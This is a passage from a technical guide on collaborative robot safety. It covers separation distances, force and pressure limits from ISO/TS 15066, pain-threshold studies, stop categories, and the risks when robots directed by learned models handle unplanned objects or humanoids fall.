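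*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed distances from the robot's base with a camera system that tracked parts of the body. The KUKA arm reached 0.8 m and moved at up to 1 m/s. It reacted in 0.1 s and stopped in 0.43 s, and the team set C to zero because nobody could enter the workspace undetected. The formula gave a separation distance of 1.17 m. A zone measured from the base must also include the arm's reach, so it extends to 1.97 m.

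In some of the schemes, the robot first slowed to 0.42 m/s, a speed calculated to keep a collision within the limits for contact with the body. The distances below leave out a further allowance for the size of each body part.

| Scheme | Measured from | Robot slows at | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed zone | Robot's base | – | 1.97 m |
| Two fixed zones | Robot's base | 2.13 m | 1.40 m |
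| Tracking, stop only | Nearest moving robot part | – | 1.17 m |
| Tracking, slow then stop | Nearest moving robot part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m |
| Tracking, stop only for the head | Nearest moving robot part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m (head) |

The second fixed zone shrinks the circle in which a person's presence stops the robot from about 12 m² to 6 m², but the robot has to start slowing slightly earlier than it would have stopped with one zone. Svarny and colleagues ran a pick-and-place task 20 times while a person regularly reached in to replace an object. The two tracking schemes that slowed the robot before stopping it were faster than all the other collaborative schemes, and the one that stopped only for the person's head was the fastest.

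However, the tracking relied on OpenPose, a neural network that locates joints and facial features in camera images. To avoid false alarms, the software discarded detections with a confidence below 0.6, so it would have ignored a person whom the network recognised only weakly. Svarny and colleagues state that their setup is not safety-rated, so a robot that used it to slow down early would still need a laser scanner with a protective field large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.

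A speed ramp changes the robot's speed gradually instead of suddenly at the edge of a zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory cells where the robot runs at full speed while people are outside the warning field and stops when someone reaches the edge of the protective field. Between those two edges, the robot's speed falls in proportion to the person's distance from the protective field, so it moves at half speed when the person is halfway.

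They were mainly interested in the size of the protective field. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep stopping it. A small field avoids these stops but requires harder braking or a lower speed. In the example robot, cutting the field from 2.18 m to 1.87 m would require 58% harder braking or a speed of 0.73 m/s. If the robot would otherwise always move at top speed, the lower speed would reduce output by about 16 minutes' worth an hour. The smaller field would make up for this loss only if it avoided almost 200 five-second stops an hour, or 33 stops that each took 30 seconds to reset.

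To find the best field size for a real cell, Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts, then replayed the paths against each possible field and counted the stops it would have caused. In one cell, the method cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Two cells are a small sample, and non-disclosure agreements allowed only aggregated results, so other factories shouldn't expect the same gain.

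Their method also uses a learned model to find people in the camera images, but only to propose a field size. A safety engineer reviews the proposal, and the laser scanner still stops the robot, so a mistake by the model can produce a poor proposal but can't disable the protective stop. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the two companies. Those companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues recommend choosing the field during planning, before the cell goes into operation.

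Larger gains are possible if the controller recalculates the distance continuously. In a study by Scalera and colleagues, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, such a controller cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed application of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method. Those results assume near-perfect knowledge of the person's position, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a factory would achieve.

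*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a dynamic zone on a robot that uses learned components. The system surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere and recalculates its radius with the SSM formula every 0.1 s, so the spheres grow and shrink with the arm's speed. Total production time was 11% longer than without any safety interventions, a smaller increase than with a conventional scheme that adjusted speed by distance alone. The interval between calculations has to count towards the reaction time, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching at 1 m/s closes 26 cm in 0.1 s.

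Smoothing a robot's speed changes can also reduce its productivity. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025), a robot that completed six cycles a minute when uninterrupted got more done when it slowed in an outer zone than when it stopped at once. Abrupt speed changes made it more productive than smoothed ones, but they also made it jerk. Jerking is risky with a heavy or delicate load, so the most productive setting in such a test may be unsuitable for a robot that picks up unfamiliar objects.

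Pupa and colleagues also save time by limiting only the part of the robot's speed that points towards the person, so an arm that is moving away doesn't have to slow down. This works well if a planner has fixed the path in advance. A learned model that sends new targets many times a second may reverse the arm or speed it up before the safety layer has reacted. An arm accelerating at 2.5 m/s² gains almost 0.4 m/s during a reaction time of 0.15 s. It is safer to calculate with the highest speed that the safety controller permits, whatever the arm's current direction.

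### People who run or fall

The formula protects people who walk. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from ISO 13855 and limits the standard to people aged 14 and over. If someone ran towards the example robot at 3.2 m/s with an arm stretched out, and the position error was the full 0.10 m, their hand would reach the robot about 0.3 s after detection, while the robot was still moving at about 0.6 m/s.

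Designing for this speed would require a separation of 3.06 m instead of 2.18 m. The risk assessment may justify the shorter distance in a factory where people rarely run, but it is harder to justify in a shop or school, where children run and someone might trip over the robot's base. There, the designer could lower the robot's speed, or limit the force of a collision in case the robot and a person get too close.

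### When the model picks up a long or heavy object

A robot that follows spoken instructions may pick up objects that nobody measured in advance. The calculated distance from people can then be too short, even when every sensor, controller and brake works as specified.

Suppose the example arm holds its gripper 0.8 m from the axis of its base, so its fixed zone has a radius of 0.8 + 2.18 = 2.98 m. Someone asks the robot to put away a broom, and the model directs the arm to grasp it so that 0.6 m of the handle sticks out beyond the gripper. With the broom, the arm now reaches 1.4 m. As the arm turns, the tip of the broom moves at 1.75 m/s, while the gripper moves at 1.0 m/s.

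The safety layer may not detect either change. The safety controller normally calculates the speed of a fixed point on the tool, which still moves at 1.0 m/s. The broom passes above the plane of a floor-level scanner. A body-tracking system that measures from the robot's links leaves out the handle, although ISO/TS 15066, as quoted by Svarny and colleagues, defines the distance from "any moving hazardous part of the robot system".

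Carrying a heavy object lengthens the stopping time because the brakes can produce only a limited torque. If a cast-iron pan increases the total inertia by half, the stopping time rises from 0.40 s to 0.60 s and the stopping distance from 0.20 m to 0.30 m. Braking takes even longer if the arm is moving down, because part of the torque has to support the weight.

| Object in the gripper | Tip speed | Stopping time | Zone radius needed |
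|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.0 m/s | 0.40 s | 2.98 m |
| Sticks out 0.6 m | 1.75 m/s | 0.40 s | 3.84 m |
| Raises inertia by half | 1.0 m/s | 0.60 s | 3.40 m |
| Does both | 1.75 m/s | 0.60 s | 4.34 m |

These are calculated values, and real arms will differ. Svarny and colleagues assumed an empty gripper when they calculated their safe contact speed, so their result doesn't show how much an unplanned load would change that speed. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 includes a test procedure, intended for older types of robot, with measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension. An assessor should check which of these values the integrator used. If a robot can carry 5 kg but the integrator calculated with 1 kg workpieces to save space, a 4 kg pan is within the robot's rating but outside the safety calculation.

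Robots often cannot brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues point out that the drive train and the load on the workpiece limit how hard a robot with a large payload can brake. A sudden stop could also pull the object out of the gripper.

The most robust solution is to calculate the radius for the full rated payload and the longest object the gripper could hold, measuring from the object's far end. If the resulting zone is too large, the safety controller can limit the robot to the reduced speed of 250 mm/s until a safety-rated sensor has checked the object. At that speed, the worst combination in the example's table needs a radius of 2.93 m, which fits within the existing zone. A light barrier beside the pick-up point could check the length, and a safety-rated force measurement could check the weight.

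The learned model can use its own estimate of the object to choose a better grasp. That estimate shouldn't be used to allow full speed, for the same reason that it shouldn't be used to mute a protective stop. Where rated checks are too expensive, the integrator can keep long and heavy objects out of the robot's reach, but someone then has to make sure that people don't leave objects such as brooms within reach.

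## Limiting force, pressure and torque

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) stops the robot before it touches anyone, so it doesn't suit tasks in which a person and a robot handle the same workpiece. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps both the force and the pressure below the limits set for each body part. Force is the total push, in newtons (N). Pressure is the force divided by the contact area, here in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²).

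The limits, like the SSM formula, come from ISO/TS 15066. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 keeps the PFL method unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues add that the annex is only informative, but that the main text refers to it and now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

### How an arm senses contact

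To detect contact, the controller in most arms calculates the torque that each joint needs to hold the arm up and move it, then subtracts this from the torque that the joint actually produces. A large difference means that something is pushing on the arm.

The cheapest way to estimate the actual torque is from the motor current, which is nearly proportional to it. However, friction in the gearbox also affects the current and varies with temperature and wear, so the estimate can be too inaccurate to reveal a light contact. A joint torque sensor avoids most of this problem because it measures the torque on the arm's side of the gearbox.

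A force-torque sensor at the wrist measures pushes on the gripper more precisely than measurements at the joints do, but it can't detect a collision with the elbow. A pressure-sensitive skin detects contact wherever it covers the arm, even where a push would produce little torque at the joints. The skin usually doesn't cover the gripper or its load.

A performance level (PL) applies to the complete force-limiting function, so the same kind of sensor may count as safety-rated on one arm and not on another. Most safety-rated limits on current arms rely on measurements at the joints. KUKA's LBR iiwa has safety-rated joint torque monitoring, and Universal Robots offers a force limit at PL d. Wrist sensors mainly serve tasks such as inserting a part, and many have no safety rating. Some robot skins, such as AIRSKIN, have their own rating. The list of safety functions in the arm's manual is the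 best place to check which limits are rated.

The force that a torque limit allows depends on the distance from the joint. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, a KUKA iiwa had a torque limit of 25 Nm, which is 31 N at 0.8 m from the joint (25 / 0.8). At 0.2 m, the same limit would allow 125 N. The researchers therefore placed the robot so that its lever arm was longest, and the allowed force lowest, when it was closest to the participant. The 31 N is the steady force that triggers the limit, and a fast collision can reach a higher peak before the arm reacts.

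Loads missing from the controller's model make the limit less accurate. Suppose the gripper holds a 2 kg object of this kind, and the arm presses down on someone's hand 0.8 m from the joint. The object's weight partly cancels the hand's upward push on the arm, so the contact force would have to reach about 51 N, instead of 31 N, to trigger the limit. If the arm pressed upwards instead, the limit would trigger too early.

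### Calculating the permitted speed of an impact

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the robot hits a body part that is free to move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something solid, such as a table. The force limit for a hand is 140 N in quasi-static contact and 280 N in transient contact, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one.

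The impact model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit in four steps:

1. A robot of effective mass m_R hits a resting body part of effective mass m_H at speed v. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved.
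2. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.
3. The tissue stores this energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).
4. Setting the two energies equal and inserting the force limit F_max gives v_max = F_max / √(μk).

The specification estimates m_R as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. For the unloaded KUKA arm that Svarny and colleagues used, m_R is about 12 kg. The table applies the formula to such an arm with a force limit of 280 N.

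| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| μ | 0.57 kg | 9.2 kg |
| Permitted speed | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Energy stored in the tissue | 0.5 J | 1.6 J |
| Time from contact to peak force | 4 ms | 30 ms |

The robot is allowed to hit a hand at more than twice the speed at which it may hit a chest, although the hand can absorb only a third as much energy. The higher speed is allowed because the hand is light and the robot pushes it away. At 1.35 m/s, the arm carries about 11 J, of which only 0.5 J compresses the tissue.

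The force on the hand peaks about 4 ms after contact, before most arms could detect the contact and brake. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before contact to keep this first peak low. The torque limit mainly reduces how hard the arm keeps pressing afterwards.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before the two could bounce apart.

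### Clamping against a table

A hand that lies on a table can't move away. In the formula, this is equivalent to a body part of infinite mass, so μ equals the robot's full 12 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permitted speed falls from 1.35 m/s to 0.15 m/s.

Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering only the force limit in this case and leaving the masses unchanged. This method would let the example arm move at 0.68 m/s. At that speed, the same spring model gives a peak force of about 640 N on a trapped hand, more than four times the limit. An integrator should therefore use the clamped formula wherever the arm could press someone against a fixed object.

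Even this formula leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after contact. The force on a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm reaches 140 N once the arm has compressed it by 1.9 mm, which takes 12 ms if the motors keep the arm moving at 0.15 m/s. A slow torque limit would react too late, so it is safer to leave gaps too wide to trap a hand or to move the arm even more slowly near the table. A robot that tidies a room can also create new places where a hand could be trapped, for example by putting a heavy box next to its path.

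### Adjusting for mass, contact area and padding

**Robot mass.** The effective mass of an arm depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. A nearly straight arm yields easily to a sideways push at its tip but hardly at all to a push along its length. Using half the moving mass is therefore an approximation. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but is too low in some postures. If the effective mass were 24 kg instead of an estimated 12 kg, a chest impact at 0.58 m/s would reach about 357 N.

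They recommend a more precise formula, m = 1 / (uᵀJM⁻¹Jᵀu), where u is the direction of impact, M describes the inertia of the arm at its joints, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The accuracy of the result depends on the model of the arm and its load. An extra 4 kg in the gripper lowers the permitted speed by 10% for contact with a person's chest and 13% for a clamped hand. It lowers the speed by less than 1% for a free hand, because the hand's own low mass determines the result.

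The pressure limit can require a lower speed than the force limit. Svarny and colleagues assumed a contact area of 1 cm² on the chest, where the pressure limit for an impact is 240 N/cm². This limits the force to 240 N and the speed to 0.50 m/s, compared with the 0.58 m/s allowed by the force limit. The reduced speed in their experiment was 0.42 m/s, which is below both values.

Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area lets the robot move twice as fast, but this holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. On the chest, force becomes the stricter limit above about 1.2 cm² (280 N ÷ 240 N/cm²), and a larger area no longer permits a higher speed.

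**Padding.** A soft cover on the arm acts as a second spring in series with the tissue. If a cover with a stiffness of 25 N/mm hits a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the combined stiffness is about 19 N/mm, and the permitted speed doubles. The cover has to be more than 11 mm thick, or it would be fully compressed before the force reached 280 N. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared the formula with collisions measured on two robot arms. For covered arms, a version of the formula that included the cover's softness was generally more accurate than the original.

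The formula gives no permitted speed for the head because ISO/TS 15066, as Svarny and colleagues read it, allows no impact there. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face. An arm that works at head height may therefore need speed and separation monitoring as well as power and force limiting.

The safety controller has to enforce the resulting speed limit, whatever the learned model requests. Some researchers limit the arm's energy in the control software instead. An "energy tank" gives the controller a fixed energy budget, and once that runs out, the controller can't add energy to the arm. This works even if a learned model chooses the movements. However, Zanella and colleagues warn that too large a budget still allows dangerous movements, and that a robot can release even a safe total too suddenly. Unless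 the tank runs on safety-rated hardware, the arm still needs a separate speed limit.

### How researchers measured the limits

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, who reported when the pressure became painful. The force limits have weaker support. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as estimates from older literature that ISO will replace when better data are available.

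ISO uses pain as the criterion because researchers can't deliberately injure volunteers. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that pain begins at a lower load than even a mild injury, so a limit based on pain should also prevent injuries.

But most people would feel pain at these limits, because the limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. A threshold is the load at which a person first feels pain, so three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limits.

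Later studies found even lower thresholds at some places on the body. Park and colleagues pressed a 1.96 cm² tip against 15 places on each of 90 men in South Korea, at 1 mm per second. The 75th percentile threshold for the palm was 119 N/cm², less than half of ISO's 260 N/cm². For the back of the hand it was 234 N/cm², slightly above ISO's limit. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of the skin and found no severe damage.

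Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 places on the body. They recorded the pressure at which pain began and the highest pressure the men could bear. For the palm, the 75th percentiles were 75–88 N/cm² for pain onset and 273–296 N/cm² for the highest bearable pressure. ISO's limit of 260 N/cm² is much closer to the second range.

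Han and colleagues argue that safety limits could be based on the maximum bearable pain, which would let robots work faster. They report little bruising and no injuries that needed treatment. This is reasonable evidence that brief contact at these loads doesn't injure healthy young men, but weak evidence that it is safe for older workers or for people who don't expect the contact. It would also be hard to justify letting robots regularly cause workers as much pain as they can bear.

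Behrens and colleagues included women among their 112 subjects and tested impacts as well as slow pressure. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg against the body, increasing the speed in small steps until the subject felt slight pain. Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so limits measured only on men may not protect women equally well.

*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pendulum test on 37 men, using a metal cylinder with a 40 mm radius and a wedge with its edge rounded to a 5 mm radius. The table compares the 75th percentiles from both pendulum studies with ISO's limits for impacts.

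| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues, foam disc | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 115 N | 272 N | 168 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 204 N | 311 N | 255 N |

All the measured values are below ISO's limits. The two studies' results may differ partly because Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place and used a disc 30 mm wide, while the subjects in the 2024 study could move with the impact. The wedge caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder, probably because it concentrated the force on a smaller area.

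The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so the choice of study affects how fast the robot can move. An integrator who used 115 N instead of 300 N for the upper arm would have to slow the robot by 62%. The lower values seem the better guide where people and robots touch every day, even though the standard doesn't require them.

Energy is another possible criterion, and energy-based injury thresholds vary less from person to person than pain does. However, Zanella and colleagues point out that these thresholds come mainly from tests on corpses and crash-test dummies and from reconstructed accidents, which show severe damage better than bruises. The same energy also hurts far more when delivered by a needle than by a foam ball, so an energy limit would still need to account for the object's shape.

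### Measuring a real collision

To check an installed robot, the integrator lets it hit a measuring device at the places where contact is most likely or most dangerous. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes how the device imitates the body. A layer of rubber or foam represents soft tissue, and a spring behind it provides the stiffness of the body part. A sensor records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a thin film records how the pressure is distributed.

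Zimmermann and colleagues criticised the standards of the time for describing the force-measuring device only briefly. ISO/TS 15066, for example, specified the springs but not the measurement setup or its uncertainty. The researchers compared three commercial devices and found that the peak force readings differed by 5% on average. At the 140 N limit, 5% is 7 N, so a reading of 137 N isn't a clear pass.

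The 2025 standard addresses part of this criticism. Hartmann and colleagues report that its Annex N specifies the damping materials, spring stiffness, calibration procedure and number of measurements. More uniform measuring devices make results easier to compare, but they can still share the same simplified model of the body.

One biomechanical objection to modeling tissue as a simple spring is that real tissue becomes stiffer as it compresses, and its resistance depends on the speed of the impact. Behrens and colleagues accept this but reply that, according to other researchers, the simple model still estimates peak force well. This supports using the model for blunt impacts, where peak force matters most.

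A measuring device bolted to a table can't move away like a free hand, so it can overstate the force on one. At 1.35 m/s, the example arm would produce a peak of about 1,280 N on a fixed device with a 75 N/mm spring, compared with a calculated 280 N on a free hand. Zimmermann and colleagues describe software corrections for the inertia and movement of the body part. These corrections make the result more realistic for a free hand, but they would hide a dangerous force if the hand could get trapped. An assessor should check whether the integrator applied a correction and whether the body part has room to move.

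Individual impacts can exceed a force limit even when the average is below it. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot hit a certified measuring device 60 times at 0.4 m/s. The average force was 98 N, with a standard deviation of 44 N. The researchers had added foam to the device and estimated that the average without it would be 117 N, with a standard deviation of 53 N. They concluded that the robot was safe because both averages were below the 140 N limit.

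This conclusion doesn't follow, because the limit applies to every contact. If the forces were roughly normally distributed, about one impact in six exceeded 140 N with the foam and about one in three would have exceeded it without the foam. An integrator should compare the highest measured force with the limit and repeat the measurement at the worst combination of speed, posture and load.

### Why a force limit doesn't protect against a blade

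Suppose a robot asked to clear a kitchen counter picks up a knife. The blade touches a person's palm along 2 cm of its edge, which is 0.1 mm wide, so the contact area is 0.02 cm². If the arm presses with 10 N, the pressure is 500 N/cm². This is almost twice the palm's limit of 260 N/cm² for clamping, although the force is 7% of the 140 N limit.

If the robot held a sponge with a contact area of 20 cm² instead, the same 10 N would produce a harmless 0.5 N/cm². The arm's force sensor reads 10 N in both cases, so the safety layer can't distinguish the knife from the sponge.

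| Object | Contact area | Force | Pressure | Share of the palm's pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife edge | 0.02 cm² | 10 N | 500 N/cm² | 192% |
| Sponge | 20 cm² | 10 N | 0.5 N/cm² | 0.2% |

On the palm, contact over an area smaller than about 0.54 cm² (140 / 260) reaches the pressure limit before the force limit. Behrens and colleagues cite a similar boundary of 0.5 cm² for sharp shapes. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a robot that works with people, but that rule can't prevent a robot directed by a learned model from picking up a sharp object.

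Lowering the force limit wouldn't solve the problem. The knife reaches 260 N/cm² at 5.2 N, about the weight of a half-kilogram object, so even the 50 N cap on Class I robots is almost ten times too high for it. A robot limited to 5.2 N would stop whenever it wiped a table firmly or misjudged the weight of a mug.

The pressure limit is also a poor measure of the danger from a blade. In the Mainz study and its successors, researchers pressed blunt tips with rounded edges slowly against the skin and measured pain. A blade that slides along the skin can cut at a much lower force than one that presses straight down. Keeping a knife's pressure below 260 N/cm² therefore wouldn't show that it was safe.

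The pressure film in the measuring device measures pressure only for the tools that the integrator tests before the robot goes into service, so it doesn't cover objects that the robot finds later. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard lists rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials as ways to reduce the risk of injury. These work well for the arm and gripper, but they don't work well for objects the robot finds later.

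If the robot has only a few known tools, the integrator can cover their sharp edges or mount them so the blade never faces a person. If the robot might pick up anything within reach, it needs SSM as well as PFL whenever the gripper holds an object that no safety-rated check has cleared.

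## Stopping the robot safely

When a person comes too close or a contact force gets too high, the safety layer usually stops the robot. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each category to a safety function in the drives.

| Stop category | What the drives do | Drive function |
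|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the torque immediately | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | Brake the robot, then cut the torque | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | Brake the robot, then hold it still under power | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

A drive turns a motor by switching current through its windings with power transistors. Safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals that switch these transistors, so the motor can't produce torque even if the main computer commands it. Synapticon's *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)* explains that the drive produces torque only while two hardware channels both carry an enabling signal.

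STO doesn't brake the motor, however. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, it is meant to prevent an unintended start, and a motor that is already turning coasts to a stop. Robot arms therefore also have mechanical brakes. In a category 0 stop on an ABB IRC5 robot, the brakes close and the motors also work as generators, which gives the shortest stopping time and distance. Two robots can need very different distances for a category 0 stop, so the category alone isn't enough to size a protective field.

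The simplest version of SS1 uses a timer. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety subfunctions* describes a safety relay that cuts the torque after a fixed delay. The relay doesn't check whether the motor is slowing down, so the designer has to assume the motor runs at full speed for the whole delay. More capable drives monitor the deceleration and cut the torque as soon as the motor brakes too slowly.

Safely limited speed (SLS) lets the robot keep working but prevents a motor from exceeding a set speed. To limit the gripper's speed as well, the safety controller has to calculate it from all the joints together. If one joint turns an arm with a reach of 0.9 m at 16° per second, the gripper moves at 250 mm/s, and a second joint turning the same way adds to that.

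### Which stops work if the main computer hangs

ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes connecting a safety sensor, such as a laser scanner, to a safety input on the robot controller, which triggers a protective stop. The emergency-stop button has its own input. On Universal Robots arms, the protective stop is category 2, so work can resume quickly, while the emergency stop is category 1 and ends with the power off.

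An enabling switch protects a technician who stands close to the robot while programming it. The robot moves only while they hold the switch in its middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a startled person might do either.

A software "stop" message may come from an app, a voice command or the learned model. It reaches the motors only if the main computer processes it.

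| Command | Trigger | Works if the main computer hangs? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | A safety sensor or an exceeded limit | Yes |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Yes |
| Enabling switch | A person lets go or squeezes harder | Yes, but only in manual mode |
| Software stop message | An app, program or learned model | No |

The table assumes that the hardware signals bypass the main computer. Even then, a category 1 stop often relies on the ordinary motion controller to calculate the braking, which may be the part that has crashed. Universal Robots' *UR3/CB3 Benutzerhandbuch* describes a backup in which pressing the emergency stop starts a 524 ms timer in each safety microprocessor. When the timer runs out, the microprocessor triggers a category 0 stop. If the controlled stop failed completely, an arm moving at 1 m/s would travel another 52 cm before then. An assessor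 should check whether the stated stopping distance covers this case.

### Measuring the stop at its worst

The manufacturer measures a stop by triggering it at a known speed and recording how long and how far each joint keeps turning. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, from the manual of an arm with a 6 kg payload, reports category 0 stops with the arm fully extended and carrying its maximum payload while the joints turned at 180° per second. The base joint swung the arm horizontally, and the next two joints moved it vertically.

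A calculation shows why these conditions matter. Suppose an arm's 20 kg mass is spread evenly over a reach of 0.9 m, and its brake produces 300 Nm of torque. The arm's moment of inertia, which measures its resistance to changes in rotation, is 5.4 kg·m² without a load and 10.3 kg·m² with 6 kg in the gripper.

| Movement | Braking time | Distance travelled by the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, empty, 90° per second | 0.03 s | 2 cm |
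| Horizontal, 6 kg, 180° per second | 0.11 s | 15 cm |
| Downwards, 6 kg, 180° per second | 0.20 s | 29 cm |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. Extending the arm also lengthens the stop, because a load's contribution to the inertia grows with the square of its distance from the joint. The 6 kg load contributes four times as much at 0.9 m as at 0.45 m. When the arm is moving down, 141 Nm of the brake's 300 Nm goes to countering gravity. An integrator who tested only the empty arm at half speed would allow 2 cm for a stop that can take 29 cm, not counting the distance travelled during the reaction time.

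Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. Typically, such a function slows the robot when its load or posture would otherwise make it take too long or travel too far to stop. This works only if the controller has the correct value for the load, which it may not if the robot, directed by a learned model, has just picked up an unfamiliar pan.

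### When a stop creates a new hazard

A stop can leave a person's hand trapped under the robot's arm. If the arm is pressing on the hand with 140 N when it stops, that force remains for as long as the brakes hold. Releasing a brake manually could increase it. In the example above, releasing the shoulder brake would let the weight of the arm and its load press down on the hand with about 157 N.

Rescuers need to support the arm before they release the brake, and they should practise this in advance. Where clamping is likely, a category 2 stop keeps the motors powered so that the arm can back away slightly. The designer has to make sure this movement can't trap someone else.

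An arm or its load can drop when the robot stops. Schneider Electric warns that Safe Torque Off (STO) cuts the torque at once, but the holding brake takes time to close. A vertical axis in free fall for 50 ms would drop 12 mm. Safe brake control avoids this by closing the brake before the drive cuts the torque. STOBER reports that German guidance suggests a second, redundant brake system if people may be underneath.

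The gripper may need separate protection. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system neither protects nor monitors the tool. A gripper that needs power to hold a load could drop it if it loses power. A 6 kg load falling 1 m would hit the floor with 59 J of energy. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power, but it would also keep hold of a trapped finger, so it needs a manual release.

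A process can continue after the robot stops. If a robot stops while frying something, the hob keeps heating the pan, even if the robot's drives and brakes worked correctly. Half a litre of oil at 180°C that absorbs 1 kW would reach about 370°C, where it can ignite without a flame, in roughly three minutes. The hob needs its own temperature cut-out or a timer that switches it off if the robot doesn't resume.

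### The energy of a falling humanoid

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the drives cut the torque. For a 65 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the available energy is

E = m × g × h = 65 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 570 J

The 570 J is more than 1,000 times the 0.5 J that the hand absorbs in a permitted impact, and about 360 times the 1.6 J for the chest. It is an upper bound, because the centre of mass doesn't drop all the way to the floor, joint friction absorbs some of the energy, and a person in the way would absorb only part of the rest.

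Even a partial fall exceeds the limits. If the robot is 1.8 m tall, has its mass spread evenly and topples stiffly around its feet, it has released about 77 J of potential energy by the time it has tilted 30°, and its head is moving at 2.7 m/s. The power and force limiting formula would permit about 0.5 m/s for the head hitting a person's chest.

### Stopping on two legs

One alternative is to keep the motors powered and bring the robot to a balanced standstill. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens built such a system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 × 1.5 m cell (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). A light curtain, an emergency-stop button and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio to the robot's onboard computer, which told the walking software to halt.

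Ding and colleagues compared this chain with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power. The conventional chain has a total PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the limit for PL e. In the humanoid, the radio link and the balancing software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a PFH for that software, and the onboard computer isn't safety-rated, so they don't claim a performance level for the complete system.

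Tests of communication failure used four methods of causing it, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than 20%. None of the four methods crashed the robot's own computer, and such a crash could disable both the stop command and the robot's balance.

Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, assuming normal radio delays. If the radio fails just as someone enters, the robot reacts only after a timeout of up to 192 ms, and the total rises to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers an extra 24 cm during the added delay. The G1 is also about 1.3 m tall, so if it fell across the width of the cell, its head could land outside, since a light curtain can't physically stop it.

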